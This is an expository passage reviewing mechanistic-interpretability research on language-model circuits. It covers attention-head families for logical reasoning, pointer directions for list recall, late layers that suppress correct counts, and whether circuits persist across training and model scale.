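Copying and translating words involve little reasoning. *A Implies B* (2024), by researchers at Purdue University and Google, studies a task that takes several steps. In one example, the prompt contains two rules: if A or B is true, then C is true, and if D is true, then E is true. Given that A and D are true and B is false, the model has to determine whether C is true.

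After a few worked examples, the model has to write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "A is true". To choose the first letter, it must find the rule about C, find the facts that the rule needs, and pick the one that makes C true. On the version with only "or", Gemma-2-9B wrote correct proofs about 83 percent of the time and Mistral-7B about 70 percent. Gemma-2-27B reached 86 percent on a version that also included "and".

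The researchers compared each prompt with one that asked about E instead of C. The correct first letter is then D. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output from the other prompt and measured how far the model shifted from A to D. Next, they replaced only the head's queries, keys or values. In Gemma-2-9B, this revealed four families of heads:

1. Rule-locating heads attend from the C in the question to the C at the end of the right rule. Head 19.11 puts more than 85 percent of its attention there. Replacing its query has a large effect.
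2. Mover heads carry this information to the final colon, where the answer begins. Replacing the values of head 23.6 matters, but replacing its queries or keys does not. Its attention pattern is therefore much the same whichever letter the question asks about, and only the content it moves changes.
3. Fact-processing heads attend from the colon to the relevant fact. Replacing their queries matters.
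4. Decision heads attend to the letter that comes first in the answer. Replacing their queries matters here too.

In another test, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules. This doesn't change the answer, but it changes where a head must attend to look up a given rule. When the researchers inserted keys from the swapped prompt at the positions of the rules, the model's preference for A fell, and the keys with the largest effect belonged to the rule-locating heads. Because pairs of heads in Gemma-2-9B share their keys, this test could identify only the pair. The earlier test on queries showed which head in the pair was responsible.

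To test whether these heads are enough, the researchers let 13 of them work normally and fixed all other heads to their outputs from the prompt about E. The table shows the resulting lead of A over D as a share of the model's normal lead. A value of −1 means the model favours D as strongly as it normally favours A.

| Heads left to work normally | Share of normal lead |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
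| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All but the mover heads | −0.40 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 |

The model can't produce these results by recalling a stored answer, because the letters and truth values vary from prompt to prompt. The later heads also depend on the output of the earlier ones. In this sense the model reasons. But most of the steps are lookups in the prompt, and the specifically logical step is choosing "A is true" over "B is false" because the rule contains an "or". The researchers show which heads attend to the right fact, but they mostly analyze attention patterns, which explain less about how those heads select a fact that helps over one that doesn't. They also leave the models' errors to future work, although 17 percent of Gemma-2-9B's proofs and 30 percent of Mistral-7B's are wrong.

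A model can be good at the task without a neat division into families. The researchers also trained three-layer transformers on these problems, and those models were almost perfect, making fewer mistakes than Gemma and Mistral. The three-layer models' mechanism was much harder to analyze because the same components processed facts and wrote the proof. These models also began working out the answer earlier than Gemma and Mistral, which do little with the rules and facts until the question appears.

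Gemma-2-27B has the same four families, but some of its fact-processing heads affect the answer directly, without going through the decision heads. It also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". The researchers did not find that such heads played a strong role in the 9-billion-parameter model. That difference may come from the task as much as from model size, since the smaller model's task did not require distinguishing the two words.

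### Reasoning written out step by step

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) extended this work to longer problems, in which a model writes out a chain of inferences from a total of 8 to 18 rules and facts. They studied five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models were least certain at tokens where they had to select a premise, decide whether to stop adding premises, or choose a rule. Most other tokens in the chain were easy to predict.

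For each kind of decision, Nguyen and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differed only in the facts or rules behind it. They then inserted a group of heads' outputs from the original prompt into a run on the altered one and calculated

sufficiency = (lead after patching − lead in altered prompt) / (lead in original prompt − lead in altered prompt)

The lead is the logit of the original choice minus that of the altered choice. Sufficiency is the fraction of the lost lead that patching restores. If the lead is 4 on the original prompt, −2 on the altered one and 3 after patching, sufficiency is (3 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.83. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching a single head can give a sufficiency of about 0.3 when the model chooses a rule.

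About 3 percent of a model's heads (30 of 1,024 in Llama), selected separately for each decision, restored nearly all of the lead for selecting premises and rules, and 60 to 85 percent of it for stopping. Results were similar when the reasoning was in more natural language. The heads that read facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers. Most small groups of these heads restored far less of the lead, probably because many heads read the same information.

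Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the heads they found on artificial puzzles matter for other reasoning tasks. They zeroed the outputs of the most important reading and deciding heads, again about 3 percent of all heads, and tested the models on two existing reasoning benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProofWriter. Accuracy fell to around the level of guessing (for Microsoft's phi-4, to 35 and 41 percent), and the output often kept the format of a proof but contained wrong inferences. Zeroing the same number of random heads had little effect on accuracy.

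The same heads therefore contribute on inputs that were not used to find them. It is less clear whether they are specific to logic. Many of them read information from the prompt, and in one example the ablated model could no longer process the problem at all. With more natural prompts, accuracy on ProntoQA fell to almost zero, which is worse than guessing, so the ablation must have damaged more than the choice between answers. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, also fell, though by less. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that setting outputs to zero can itself disrupt a model.

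A model can have such heads and still be unreliable. Before any ablation, Qwen3-8B got about 65 percent of the inference steps right in the artificial puzzles, and Llama got about 50 percent right.

### What circuits add when behaviour settles the question

As of late 2026, AI models have solved open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A correct new proof shows that a model can do such work on new inputs, without anyone having to find a circuit. We can also settle many other questions about what models can do by observing their behaviour. For example, we no longer need a diagram of the circuit that solves a two-rule logic puzzle to show that language models can reason in several steps.

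A circuit can provide information that a test score can't about why a model fails at something that looks easy. The model may never have worked out the right answer, or it may have worked it out but the result never reached the output. These two problems call for different remedies and predict different failures elsewhere.

### A list that gets too crowded

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used the circuit from the sentences about Mary and John to explain a different failure in GPT-2 small. The prompt lists some objects to buy, such as a cup, a pen and a ball, then lists all but one again in a different order. The model has to supply the missing object. It succeeds 64 percent of the time with three objects and does worse as the list grows. It is strongly biased towards the last object in the first list.

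Merullo and colleagues started with the S-inhibition heads, which steer name movers away from the repeated name. They used singular value decomposition to split each head's OV matrix into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction. Composition scores for whole heads had been too noisy to pick out heads known to work together. When they scored the components separately, one or two in each S-inhibition head stood out. For example, one component of head 8.6 fits the QK matrix of name mover 9.9 far better than the head's other 63 do.

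They then replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of one such direction. Depending on the multiple, head 9.9 avoided either the first name or the second, whatever the names were. The direction therefore works as a pointer to a position in the list.

One direction is enough for two names but not for a long list. Merullo and colleagues combined three directions, from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and tried 21 settings of each, or 9,261 combinations. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made head 9.9 attend to different objects. The regions shrank with each added object and began to fragment at around nine or ten objects.

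When the researchers set the three components to a point in the region for the correct object, accuracy with three objects rose from 64 to 86 percent. With eight objects it reached about 51 percent, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The improvement was smaller for longer lists, as expected if the space is crowded.

This repair is unusable in practice because choosing the right region requires knowing the position of the answer, but the result shows that the copying step works much better once it gets a clear pointer. It also suggests that crowding is only part of the problem. With three objects the regions are still large, yet the unmodified model gets more than a third of the answers wrong, so it must often be choosing the wrong region.

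### Counts that don't reach the output

Language models are known to struggle with counting the letters in a word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most of the models did little better than guessing. The Gemma and Qwen base models nearly always gave the same answer, typically "1".

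Datta and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to read the count from the residual stream. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time in most layers, even for words that were not in their training data. They did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information gets lost on the way, and no single head specialises in moving it.

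The researchers followed the answer from layer to layer with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at each depth. On questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong, the last two layers widened the gap in probability between its answer and the correct one. The final layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points and its MLP added another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect came from the final MLP layer, which added about 7.5 points.

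Datta and colleagues conclude that these late components suppress a correct count. The probes show that the count is in the stream, but a probe can find information that the model never uses. The logit lens shows at which layers the wrong answer becomes more likely. Neither method shows that the model would answer correctly without the late layers, and the researchers did not try to correct the errors by changing those layers. Their claim that scale doesn't help is based on models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about current models.

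Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) did attempt a correction in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, on the related task of counting list items. Some models tend to replace odd numbers with even ones. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted every list of ten items but only 5 percent of lists of eleven. When models answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true count 85 to 96 percent of the time.

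The proposed correction was to multiply the output of one late MLP layer by −0.5. It fixed about 20 percent of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen2.5-32B and 25 percent in the 14-billion-parameter version, but only 5.5 percent in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. Even in Qwen, the correction fixed 84 answers in one test but broke 182, so the layer evidently does more than overwrite correct counts. Ait Hou and colleagues warn against assuming that two models with the same error share a cause.

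*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) comes closer to a mechanism that predicts when a model will fail. When a model has to count repetitions of a word, an MLP layer 85 to 93 percent of the way through the network can replace the correct count with a fixed wrong answer, depending on the input format. In Llama-3.2-3B, putting commas between the words preserves the correct count. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the commas change the residual stream too little to prevent the error.

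### Do circuits survive more training and larger models?

An explanation of this kind is more useful if it still holds after further training or in a larger model. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. At each of up to 154 saved stages, they searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance. They did this for four tasks: the names task, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, completing a year later than a given one, and making a verb agree with its subject.

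Name movers and copy suppression heads appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size, after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens. Individual heads later weakened or stopped performing their function, but others took over and performance did not drop. On the names task, which Tigges and colleagues examined most closely, the overall algorithm stayed the same and was similar across model sizes, though larger models used more components to carry it out. A statement such as "head 9.9 is a name mover" may therefore stop being true as training continues, while the description of the algorithm still holds.

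All four tasks are easy enough for small models, and beyond a certain size larger models hardly do better, so it is not very surprising that the mechanism stays the same. On harder tasks, the mechanism varies more with model size. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter for few-shot learning in the smallest model but hardly at all in larger ones. Gemma-2-27B solves logic puzzles with some heads and connections that the 9-billion-parameter model doesn't seem to use.

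The core of a circuit can form very early. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), OLMo 1B has two of the three heads of its final induction circuit after 10 billion tokens, or 0.3 percent of its training. The circuit has only three heads, though, so one more or one fewer would change this result a great deal.

Researchers can also find different circuits when they use different texts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits found in Pythia models with different samples of inputs. The connections that recur across samples account for more than 99 percent of the performance gap that the circuits are supposed to close, so most of the variation between circuits makes little difference to performance.

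How stable a circuit looks depends on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that a median of 88.6 percent of the parts recur across inputs to the same task when circuits are made of heads and whole MLP layers, compared with 3.9 percent when they are made of single neurons. A model can therefore use the same heads and layers on nearly every input while the neurons it uses inside those layers change. In OLMo-2-1B, reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined.
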